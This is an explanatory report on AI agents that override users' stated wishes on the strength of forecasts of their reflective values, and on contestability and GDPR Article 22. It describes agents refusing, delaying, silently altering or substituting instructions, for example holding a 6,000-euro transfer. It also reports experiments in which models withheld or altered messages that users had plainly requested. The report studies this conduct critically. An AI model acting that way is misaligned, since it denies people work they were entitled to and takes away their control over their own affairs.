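# Contestability and appeal rights when an AI overrides a person's stated wishes

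## When an AI acts against what a person asked for

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, such as booking travel, answering email or moving money, without waiting for approval of each step. It usually does what the person asks. But an agent that has worked for someone for months also holds a lot of information about her, which a developer could use to predict what she would want if she thought a matter over. If the agent follows that prediction when it conflicts with her clear instruction, she may reasonably want to know why and to have the decision changed.

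*Contestability* means that people affected by a system's decisions can challenge them and get them changed. An *appeal* is a formal request for someone with the power to change a decision to examine it again. A system can be contestable without offering appeals, for example if it has a button that reverses whatever the agent has done. A complaints desk provides neither contestability nor appeals if its staff can apologise for decisions but not change them.

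Most existing rules on challenging automated decisions are meant for cases such as loans and dismissals, in which an organisation decides something about a person. They only partly fit an AI agent that sets aside its user's instruction, because the agent is deciding something for her, in her name and supposedly by her own standards.

### Terms and an example

A *stated wish* is a person's request or instruction at the time they give it. *Reflective values are* what a person would value after more information, time and thought. A *value forecast* is a model's prediction of the reflective or future values of a person or population. An *override* is an AI's choice to refuse, delay, alter or replace a stated wish because a value forecast conflicts with it.

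In a hypothetical case, a woman in the EU tells her AI agent on Tuesday to send 6,000 euros of her savings to her brother, whose rent is due on Friday. The agent holds the payment because it forecasts an 80% chance that she would regret the transfer on reflection. This hold overrides her stated wish, which is to send the money. Her reflective values are whatever she would conclude about the money and her brother after a few quiet days considering the facts.

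Even if the 80% forecast is accurate, one in five people in her position would not regret the payment. The forecast also covers only her regret if she sends the money, and she could be even more likely to regret leaving her brother without his rent. People also sometimes regret a loss and still think they did the right thing, so regret is a rough proxy for reflective values.

An override can take several forms, and they differ in how easily the person would discover them if the agent gave no notice.

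| Form | What the agent does with the payment | What she would notice without any notice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to send the money | The money is still in her account |
| Delay | Holds the money, perhaps past Friday | Little, until her brother calls |
| Alteration | Sends 2,000 euros | A smaller debit than she expected |
| Substitution | Puts the 6,000 euros in a fixed-term deposit | A transaction she never requested |

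The agent could do any of these openly or silently. Silence damages contestability most, because people cannot challenge a decision they do not know about. On Wednesday, delay looks like the mildest choice, since she can still easily get what she wants. By Saturday it has had the same effect as a refusal, and some of the burden has fallen on the brother, who gave the agent no instruction and whose values it never tried to predict.

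### Cases that resemble an override

An agent can depart from an instruction for reasons unrelated to a value forecast, the simplest being misunderstanding. If the woman has two brothers and the agent pays the wrong one, it has failed to carry out her wish but has not overridden it. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, notes that even a system with no autonomy can look rebellious when it has misread a command. She can correct a misunderstanding by repeating the instruction more clearly, but this does not help against an override, because the agent already understood her.

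An override is harder to identify when an assistant has to interpret a loose request. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how it wants its assistant Claude to behave, calls for reading requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, and giving her several is ordinary good service. Interpretation becomes override when the assistant puts its theory of what she really wants ahead of what she plainly asked for.

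A refusal made to protect other people does not depend on the user's reflective values. Suppose the agent stops the transfer because the receiving account belongs to a gang that defrauds pensioners. It would still refuse if it were certain that she would endorse the payment for the rest of her life. In the savings example, the agent would release the money if it expected her to keep endorsing her decision. Refusals that protect the user from herself fall between these two kinds. A fixed rule against giving self-harm advice does not depend on a forecast about this particular user, although part of its justification is that most people would later be glad of it.

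Mirsky's main example is also protective. A guide dog learns to disobey when its handler tells it to step forward and a car is close. Mirsky describes a five-step procedure, developed with Stone, that generalises this behaviour to artificial agents. The agent keeps standing goals such as the handler's safety, interprets the immediate command, infers the plan behind it, and checks whether that plan is consistent with both the command's purpose and the standing goals. If it finds a conflict, it mediates by proposing another plan, seeking clarification or, if necessary, overriding the command. The analogy only partly fits the savings agent. The dog reacts to a car that is really there, and the handler will agree with it within seconds. The savings agent is acting on a prediction that the woman will regret the payment, and if the payment never goes out, nobody will find out whether she would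 have.

An AI can also ask for confirmation before changing a request. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces an example from the October 2026 edition in which a user asks for chicken pad Thai from any nearby restaurant. An old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy. The approved response is to find a restaurant, mention the allergy before ordering and ask whether to add a note. OpenAI marks two other responses as bad: ordering without regard to the allergy, and adding the note without asking. It objects to adding the note without asking because this uses private information outside its original setting, but the example also shows that an AI can change a request to help someone without that person noticing.

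A question of this kind leaves the decision with the user. The agent overrides her wishes if it keeps holding the money after she answers yes. It can also override them through neglect, by putting the question somewhere she will not look before Friday and treating her silence as a no.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that an AI should serve what people would want, not simply what they ask for, goes back at least to *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in 2004. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) summarises his argument that people are probably confused, biased and inconsistent, so building an AI that acts on their current wishes would be a mistake. Instead, a superintelligence should try to work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed and had more time to deliberate. Yudkowsky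 was writing about all of humanity and a system powerful enough to shape its future. An AI handling one person's bank transfer is a much smaller case, but the reasoning has the same structure.

The obvious difficulty is computing the answer. A more recent proposal replaces the philosophical question with an empirical one about where people's values are heading. A language model predicts how the public will answer questions on contested moral issues, and researchers compare the predictions with surveys that have tracked American opinion since 1972. The long-run forecasts predict what people would value if they had material security, good information, time to deliberate and freedom from political manipulation. Somebody has to choose those conditions, and the choice is political because different conditions give different forecasts.

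For that reason, the proposal recommends that developers disclose their forecasting methods before deployment, regularly check the forecasts against new survey data and publish the results, and involve a range of outside groups in choosing the conditions. It also recommends an appeals process for contested forecasts, and that nobody use a forecast to justify overriding explicit present preferences without a democratic mandate. Under the proposal, a forecast can inform a decision about values but has no authority to settle it.

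These recommendations are about populations, so some fit the savings example better than others. A democratic mandate is a natural check on a forecast that would shape a model used by millions of people, but voters don't decide what happens to one woman's 6,000 euros. A legislature could in principle give a mandate of sorts by authorising agents to hold large payments for a day or two. Without such a law, a literal reading of the ban forbids the hold. The call for appeals applies more easily, although appealing against a published forecast about public opinion would be very different from appealing against a private forecast about one customer.

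Consent is the more obvious safeguard for an individual, and Laukkonen and his co-authors, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, put it at the centre of their argument. They want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but they recognise that such a system could carry hidden moral assumptions, push its users towards a narrow set of values and justify this as kindness. They therefore distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to bring her immediate actions into line with her own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals for her. Some people may want an assistant that just follows instructions, and others should be free to choose one that holds them to their long-term aims.

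By that standard, the hold is legitimate only if the woman chose an agent of the second sort, which may be hard to establish. Agreeing to "help with my finances" during setup gives the agent little authority to block a gift to a relative. Laukkonen and colleagues list how users can meaningfully consent among the neglected questions, along with which values a system promotes and who specifies them.

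Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, starts from the law of professional relationships, in which a *fiduciary*, such as a lawyer or physician, must act loyally and in the best interests of a person who depends on their expertise. Erickson argues that conversational agents designed to come across as advisers should meet the same standard, and that in practice the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy them. Acting in a user's best interests could mean not fulfilling every request, which seems to permit overrides. Erickson addresses this objection with the example of a user who asks for tips on the best vape. Erickson thinks the agent can warn of the risks and still provide the information, because a fiduciary is an adviser and not a moral authority. Outright refusal is reserved for egregious acts and depends on factors including how severe and likely the harm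 is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it falls on the user alone or on others.

A gift of 6,000 euros to a brother seems to call for advice at most. The fiduciary standard also covers the agent's loyalties, which a concern for reflective values alone does not. If the company behind the agent earns money on the balances its customers keep, it profits from every payment the agent holds back, and a fiduciary would have to disclose that.

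### What deployed assistants are told to do

Erickson acknowledges that conversational agents currently owe their users no fiduciary duty, but the leading companies have published their intentions. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) introduced the constitution that Anthropic uses in training its general-access Claude models. The constitution directs Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. It recognizes the user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way.

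Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". It appeals to something close to reflective values when it says that acceptable reliance on Claude is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". In the same document, Anthropic warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Anthropic also does not want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request. An agent that read "irreversible" broadly could cite this to refuse a bank transfer, which is hard to undo, but Anthropic surely did not have a month's help with the rent in mind.

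These instructions mostly call for judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules make violations easier to identify, but it generally prefers to cultivate judgement. This makes an agent's decisions harder to contest, because a person can show that the agent broke a rule far more easily than she can show that it weighed her wellbeing too heavily.

OpenAI has come closer to a rule. In its *Model Spec* (2025), since superseded, OpenAI aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. The edition of 29 October 2026 addresses predicted regret. According to passages quoted by thezvi, a model that privately decides what someone really wants undermines human agency and risks paternalism or worse. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email and may help her think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide "as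 a decision the user has already made". In another example, from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a user is comparing job offers. The model can apply a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it.

OpenAI has also considered conflicts between a user's earlier and later instructions. If a user once told the model not to let her order sweets on impulse and now asks for a lava cake, the model should check with her first. If she still wants the cake, the model should order it, because a later instruction overrides an earlier one of equal authority. thezvi would let people bind themselves more tightly, with at least considerable friction before they could undo an earlier rule. This disagreement would matter in the savings example if the woman had told her agent in January to stop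 her lending money to family. The dispute would then be about which of her two stated wishes should win. She gave no such instruction, so the agent has only its forecast to justify the hold.

Both companies want their models to consider what a user would think on reflection, and both leave decisions about her own affairs largely to her. Under OpenAI's rule, the agent in the savings example should mention its concern and then send the money if she still wants it sent. The most natural reading of Anthropic's text implies the same. Developers could build an agent that withholds a payment because it calculates an 80% chance that she will regret it, and some of the arguments above would support that, but these two companies do not instruct their assistants to act this way.

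CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. Anthropic does not want Claude to give watered-down help while implying that it is doing its best, which rules out most silent overrides. But Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving reasons, as long as it is open about not helping. Under that rule, the woman would know on Tuesday that her payment had not gone out and could still make the transfer herself through her bank, but she might never hear about the 80%.

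## How an AI forecasts reflective values, and how often it is wrong

In the savings example, an AI agent has to take five steps to get from what it knows about its user to a decision about her money before it can override her because of a value forecast.

1. The agent gathers data. It might have two years of the woman's transactions and messages, or it might know little more than her age and country and rely on surveys of similar people.
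2. It assumes a condition of reflection, which the developer has chosen, such as a few quiet days or a year of hindsight.
3. It predicts what she would want under that condition and attaches a confidence, in her case the 80%.
4. It compares the confidence with a threshold.
5. It acts, by sending the money, asking her about it, or overriding her.

The right threshold for holding a payment depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so the data cannot determine it. An agent that minimises expected harm should hold a payment only if the odds of regret are greater than the harm of a wrongful hold divided by the harm of a regretted payment. Suppose the agent forecasts an 80% chance, or odds of four to one, that a customer will regret giving her brother money for rent. If leaving him without his rent would be more than four times as bad as a gift she regrets, the agent should send the money, even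 though she will probably regret it. A developer who sets one threshold for all payments makes this judgement in advance for every customer.

The prediction can be about a population or about one person. *Population forecasts* predict how a group will answer a question. For example, *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) describes a model that predicts a group's next answers to a survey question from a description of the group, a date, the question with its possible answers, and the group's answers in the previous survey. An individual forecast predicts where one member of the group will stand.

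### Forecasts about populations

*Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) proposes the survey-based forecasts described in the previous section and tests them on the US General Social Survey. In the larger test, Ghenis gave OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct survey results up to 2010 and had it predict the 2024 results for 16 variables, including views on abortion and trust in other people. The predictions were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a forecast that repeats the 2010 figure. The model got the direction of change right for 15 of the 16 variables but tended to predict too little change. For example, support for allowing abortion for any reason rose from 44% to 60%, but the model predicted 46%. Its training data ran to September 2021, so it may have seen results from much of the forecast period.

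Ghenis ran a cleaner test with GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began. The share of Americans who said that same-sex relations were not wrong at all had risen from 13% in 1990 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o extended the trend and predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% interval of 66% to 72%, but the actual figure was about 55%. Repeating the 2021 figure would have halved the error.

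The narrow interval is a bigger problem for overrides than the miss, because the agent compares its confidence with a threshold. Ghenis found that intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained only about 40 to 50%. The standard statistical methods used for comparison were similarly overconfident. An agent this overconfident about its user's regret would reach a 90% threshold far too often.

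Ghenis thinks the 2024 drop may be temporary, because the survey had moved mostly online, which can change how people answer sensitive questions, and 2024 was a polarised election year. Ghenis also argues that short-term swings matter less than what people would value under the better conditions that the long-run forecasts assume. One of those conditions is material security, and income gives some evidence about it. Among the highest-earning quarter of respondents, 67% accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the lowest-earning quarter. But Ghenis acknowledges that richer and poorer people also differ in education and where they live, so the gap may not be due to money.

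This defence makes the forecasts harder to contest. Anyone can compare a model's forecast for 2024 with the 2024 survey, but if the forecast is about people living in conditions that do not yet exist, its defenders can answer any survey that contradicts it by pointing out that the conditions have not been met.

Newer models also estimate changes in values poorly. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, how people in 40 countries would have answered ten World Values Survey questions in particular years between about 1999 and 2023. The models placed most countries close to their latest surveyed position. But for the ten countries that had moved clearly in one direction, they typically reproduced only 45 to 68% of the movement. Six other countries had reversed direction, and the models reproduced the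 reversal in 4 of the 24 combinations of country and model. Predicting future changes should be harder, because these changes had already happened and the models' training data probably described some of them.

### Forecasts about one person

One argument for individual forecasts is that people describe their own preferences badly. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of email scenarios and asked which email they would rather have an AI draft. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but their choices were predicted by the effort of writing the email and not at all by urgency. Across 750 comparisons, a rule based on what people said mattered to them predicted 57.7% of choices, and a rule based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%. Always guessing the more common answer would have scored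 55.2%, so even the better rule improved on that by only 6.1 percentage points.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found a similar gap with money at stake. They had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in 13 new pairs. An agent that saw a person's earlier choices matched 74% of that person's choices in the new pairs, and an agent that saw only the written instructions matched 71%. An agent needed to see only two earlier choices to do as well as one that saw the instructions. When participants were asked which agent should act for them, they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance.

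In both studies, people struggled to describe their preferences in general terms. The woman's instruction to send 6,000 euros to her brother is a choice rather than a description. If choices are better evidence, that is a reason to trust her instruction, and perhaps to distrust an agent that overrides it because she once said she wanted to save more.

Researchers have tested individual forecasts most directly with *digital twins*, language models that receive detailed information about a real person and answer questions as that person would. Early results looked strong. J. S. Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), these twins scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, where 1 means a twin matches a person's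 answers as well as the person does when asked again two weeks later. Twins based only on demographic facts scored 0.74. On economic games, which are closer to decisions about money, the interview-based twins scored 0.66.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test of digital twins, which are AI models of individual people, here built from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins answered the same questions in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.746, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.20.

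Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that a model can look accurate while having learned little about the individual, because much of its score comes from predicting the average answer to each question. When they subtracted that average, the models explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the differences between people across four datasets. In all four, giving everyone the average answer was more accurate than using the model.

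Some of what the models failed to predict was stable differences between people, not random noise. In one of the datasets, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation between them persisted. Most of this persistent variation came from particular people's views on particular questions. The model recovered about a tenth of that part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

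An agent that mostly predicts the average user's values will disagree with its user mainly when she wants something unusual. People with uncommon values would therefore be overridden most often, even if they had thought carefully about what they wanted. For example, if most customers would regret giving 6,000 euros to a brother, the agent would hold the payment even for a customer who had promised her mother that she would look after him.

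Better methods may narrow the gap. Ahn and colleagues found that a simple statistical model, trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, extracted two to three times as much from people's records as the language model did. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports that supplying only the relevant survey answers instead of the whole transcript raised exact accuracy on a pricing task from 0.573 to 0.623 in one survey wave and from 0.558 to 0.626 in another. However, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models predicting personality scores often stayed close to population averages, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

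### Present choices and reflective values

None of these studies measures reflective values, because they compare predictions with choices and answers that people gave without the extra information and time that a value forecast assumes they have.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how well an AI forecasts reflective values, because it covers whole lives. About 2,900 Americans read pairs of life stories that differed in income, longevity, relationships and working conditions, and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4, given the same pairs, picked the majority's preference in 86 to 92% of them. It also predicted a person's choice better than another respondent's choice did.

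That result is impressive, but it concerns the majority. After allowing for noise, an average of 20% of people preferred the life the majority did not, so an agent that always predicted the majority's preference correctly would still be wrong about one person in five. Giving the model a respondent's demographics and answers to eight attitude questions did not meaningfully improve its predictions. Abdel Haq and colleagues say that testing whether a model can reveal a specific individual's preferences "lies beyond what we can establish".

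People also decided fairly quickly, taking a median of 2.2 minutes per pair. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues treat the inconsistency as noise, although some people may have changed their minds. Either way, the later answer is not necessarily more reflective.

A proper test would record the forecast, give the person the conditions it assumes, and then ask her again. Even this test would be imperfect, because holding her payment could change her view. She may also not have formed a preference yet for the AI to predict. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) assumes that people often form preferences in new situations by reflecting on them, so it uses a language model to guide users through that reflection in conversation. On this view, the savings agent would do better to help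 the woman think on Tuesday than to guess what she would have thought.

Assistants can already act on their picture of a user without any such test. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models spend ten rounds of conversation with a simulated executive who had removed an employee. The executive then reversed that decision and asked for a message carrying out the new one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the message in 4 of 45 runs, and GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. When Yang retested five of the models, including Claude, without the earlier conversation, they wrote every message. Claude mostly asked the executive to explain or reconsider. This is closer to delay than to refusal, but Claude still withheld a message the executive had plainly asked for.

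Other models changed the content. In a second scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out the instruction, while 36 contained an email announcing a pause or delay instead. Yang then used scripted AI replies to test how people responded to an altered letter. Sixty participants who had asked for a letter cancelling their support for a startup received one that only suspended it. Three-quarters sent it, including 11 who said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel. Yang's experiments show that overrides happen and can succeed, but they do not test whether the models were right about what anyone would want on reflection.

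### Relatives who predict for a patient

Medicine has a longer record of this kind of prediction. When a patient cannot make decisions, a relative or other surrogate often has to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called *substituted judgment*. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios and separately asked the surrogates to predict the answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. They did not do significantly better if the patient had chosen them as surrogates or had discussed treatment preferences with them.

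Results vary by study. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median accuracy of 71% in scenarios involving cognitive impairment, and it includes a study in which prior discussion did help. All these figures measure agreement with patients' present answers about an imagined illness, so they have the same limitation as the AI studies.

Raw agreement can also hide how little surrogates know about the individual. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who considered hypothetical strokes. Surrogates were 96% accurate about whether the patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug, because almost every patient wanted it. Five patients would have refused the drug, and the surrogates identified one of them. Four of the surrogates' five predictions of refusal were wrong. Assuming that every patient wanted the drug would have been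 slightly more accurate.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends a proposal to train language models on a patient's own data to predict that patient's preferences. Nobody has yet shown that such a model predicts these preferences more accurately than a relative does. Preferences can also change unpredictably, as end-of-life preferences did for about 30% of patients in a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

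Surrogates decide for patients who cannot say what they want, and 68% accuracy may be the best anyone can do in that situation. The woman in the savings example has already given an instruction, so her agent has to be a better guide to her reflective values than that instruction is.

### When inferring preferences beats obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out mathematically when a machine can meet that standard. In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. Each action *a* has a list of features, φ(*a*), such as its cost and speed. A list of weights, θ, represents how much the person cares about each feature. An action's value to her is the weighted sum θ · φ(*a*). She knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders.

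The person is also fallible. She orders action *a* with probability proportional to exp(θ · φ(*a*)/β), so she orders better actions more often. She almost always orders the best action when β is close to zero, and her orders become almost random as β grows very large.

Milli and colleagues define the *autonomy advantage* as the expected value of the robot's action minus the expected value of the action a person ordered. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. They prove that the advantage is never negative if the robot's model is correct and it takes the best action given everything it has learned, including the person's latest order. Obeying is always an option, so the robot departs from the order only if it expects another action to be better for the person. In the long run, the advantage is larger for people who make more mistakes, but the robot takes longer to learn what those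 people want.

The proof depends on the robot having the right model. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that the person cared about from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed too often, which could leave the person worse off than if it had simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features was much safer, because the robot became more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than one that always obeyed.

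The savings agent's model could easily be missing a feature. Suppose it includes the woman's bank balance and the interest she earns, but not her obligations to her brother. The agent could then explain her order to send 6,000 euros only as a mistake or as a wish to have less money. It would treat the order as evidence that she makes poor decisions, when it should treat it as a sign that the model is incomplete.

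Milli and colleagues propose a check for this problem. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, estimates the weights that would make that single order most likely. If its model has the right features, the action it would choose using that estimate should nearly always match the one the person ordered. If the two often differ, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

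Their model favors overrides in one respect, because it assumes that the person's weights are fixed and that her orders are imperfect signs of them. This assumption doesn't hold for someone who works out what she values by thinking about the decision.

### How often an override would be right

Most overrides can be wrong even when the forecaster is usually right. Suppose that 95% of stated wishes match people's reflective values, and that the forecaster is right 90% of the time, both when they match and when they do not. These figures are illustrative assumptions, and none of the studies above measured either one.

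Out of 1,000 requests, 50 conflict with the person's reflective values, and the forecaster correctly flags 45 of them. It also wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. If the agent overrides all 140 flagged requests, only 45 of the overrides (32%) are correct. Obeying every request would give people what they want on reflection 950 times. Overriding the flagged requests lowers that to 900, even if every correct override produces exactly the right result.

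The result depends heavily on how often stated wishes are right. The table varies that assumption and keeps the forecaster's accuracy at 90%.

| Stated wishes that match reflective values | Overrides per 1,000 requests | Correct overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 108 | 8% |
| 95% | 140 | 32% |
| 90% | 180 | 50% |
| 80% | 260 | 69% |

If a forecaster is equally accurate whether or not a person's stated wish matches their reflective values, most of its overrides are correct only when it is right more often than stated wishes are. People probably regret bets placed at three in the morning more often than they regret helping with a relative's rent, so a forecaster with the same accuracy on both could be useful for overriding the bets but do harm if it blocked the rent payments.

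An agent could also improve its record by acting only on its most confident forecasts, if its confidence is reliable. If the 80% in the savings example were well calibrated, it would already take the base rate into account, and customers would regret the payment in four out of five such cases. To show that the figure was calibrated, the developer would need to have made similar forecasts about other customers, let their payments go through, and found out how many regretted it.

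## What Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person who has been overridden

An agent that overrides people based on a value forecast will sometimes be wrong, so those people need a way to challenge it. In the EU, they would start with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU law on personal data. Article 22 restricts automated decision-making. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines this as using technical means to decide something about a person without meaningful human involvement.

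France's 1978 data protection law barred judges from basing decisions about a person's conduct on an automated profile, and barred officials and companies from relying on such a profile alone. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive turned this into a right not to be subject to such decisions, and the GDPR kept that right in Article 22.

No court has applied Article 22 to an AI agent that refused its own user. The article probably covers a hold on 6,000 euros that lasts past the day the rent is due, although the company behind the agent could dispute nearly every step of that argument. It almost certainly does not cover small overrides, such as adding an unrequested note to a takeaway order.

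### A ban with exceptions

Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The text describes a right not to be subject to such decisions. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 22 prohibits them in principle, whether or not the person invokes it. A company therefore may not go ahead simply because no one has objected.

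A company therefore needs an exception before its agent makes such a decision. There are three:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller, the body that decides why and how to process her data.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards apply to overrides that the GDPR permits. If no exception applies, the override was unlawful, and the woman in the savings example could complain to a data protection authority or sue without showing that the forecast was wrong.

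Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, which include information about health, religion and philosophical beliefs. A company may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The Court of Justice held in 2022 (C-184/20) that data indirectly revealing these matters are also sensitive. A forecast of what someone would value after reflection closely resembles a guess about her philosophical beliefs, but no court has decided whether it counts as sensitive data. The developer would argue that an 80% chance of regretting a payment is a prediction about money, though this would be harder to defend if the agent had derived that figure from messages about her church or her depression.

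### Is a held payment a decision?

The GDPR does not define "decision". In *SCHUFA*, a German credit agency of that name gave a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. To close this gap, the Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

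The ruling would matter if one company predicted whether a user would regret a payment and another ran the agent. If the agent nearly always held a payment when it received a regret score of 80%, the company that supplied the score might have made the decision. But the Court was dealing with credit scores, and nobody has tested its reasoning on a score that an agent uses to refuse its user's instructions.

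It is also arguable whether the hold counts as a decision. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so a refusal can be a decision. However, a bank that refuses a loan is deciding what to do with its own money, while the agent is refusing to move the woman's money. The agent's developer might compare the hold to a banking app failing to load, which is annoying but isn't a decision about anyone.

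The comparison to a failed app suits a malfunction better than an override, because the app would have failed for any customer, while the agent assessed this one and acted on the result. Article 22 expressly covers decisions based on profiling. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including her economic situation, preferences and behaviour, and a forecast that she will regret a choice easily fits that definition.

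A request for confirmation leaves the decision with her, unless the agent treats her silence as a no. If it does, it has arguably made a decision by Friday.

### How much human involvement is enough

No employee looks at the payment in the savings example, so the hold appears to be solely automated. Adding a token reviewer would not take the decision outside Article 22. In 2023, in an earlier case that drivers brought against Uber, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated some dismissals for alleged fraud as automated because the human part in them was little more than symbolic. Whether reviewers could give more than token review to the number of overrides that agents might produce is a separate, empirical question.

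The company has a better argument, that the woman is herself a human involved in the decision. If the agent tells her about the hold at once and lets her release the payment with one tap, the final decision is arguably hers. But the hold took effect before she had any say, and the human intervention that Article 22 guarantees must come from the controller's side. A court could still reasonably treat a hold she can lift immediately as a request for confirmation. The argument would fail if the agent kept holding the money after she tapped to release it.

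### Whether the effect is significant

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by ending a contract. A short hold probably doesn't, so the woman would have to show that it affected her in a similarly significant way. In guidelines finalised in 2018, EU data protection authorities say to consider whether a decision significantly affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, has a prolonged or permanent impact, or leads to exclusion or discrimination.

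The best recent guide to Article 22 is the fine of 824,990,000 euros that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to CNIL, the French authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber automatically deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily when it suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently when customers gave a driver low ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions, and considered them significant because drivers with blocked accounts could not carry passengers or earn money through the platform.

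Some of the deactivations were temporary, so by the authority's reasoning a temporary hold can still fall under Article 22. The comparison is weaker on harm, because the drivers lost income, while the woman still has her 6,000 euros and can probably send them through her bank. The finding also comes from an authority whose fines can be challenged in court under the GDPR, so judges may yet decide differently which decisions Article 22 covers.

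The amount of money alone doesn't determine whether Article 22 applies. In C-203/22, another Court of Justice case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court answered the Austrian court's questions on the basis that Article 22 applied. Being refused a phone contract can matter more than a delay to a much larger payment.

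In the savings example, the deadline probably matters most. But her brother would be the one missing rent, and Article 22 concerns effects on her, as the person subject to the decision. She would have to rely on her broken promise, the damage to their relationship and the loss of control over her savings. No court has decided whether losing control of one's own money for a few days is significant in itself.

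Article 22 refers to "a decision", and no court has ruled on whether many small overrides can be assessed together. An agent could shorten its user's angry emails, order smaller desserts for her and postpone her late-night purchases for years without making one decision that is significant on its own. Together, these changes could affect her life more than a single late payment.

### Who answers for the override

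The controller is normally the company that runs the agent. That company designed the forecast, chose its input data and set the threshold for acting on it. If a bank offers the agent but uses another company's forecasting service, the two may be joint controllers, depending on how far each decides why and how to use her data.

The company might instead say that it only processes data on the woman's behalf. Under the GDPR, a *processor* follows the controller's instructions, and much of what an agent does fits that description. If she tells the agent to find last month's electricity bill, she alone decides the purpose.

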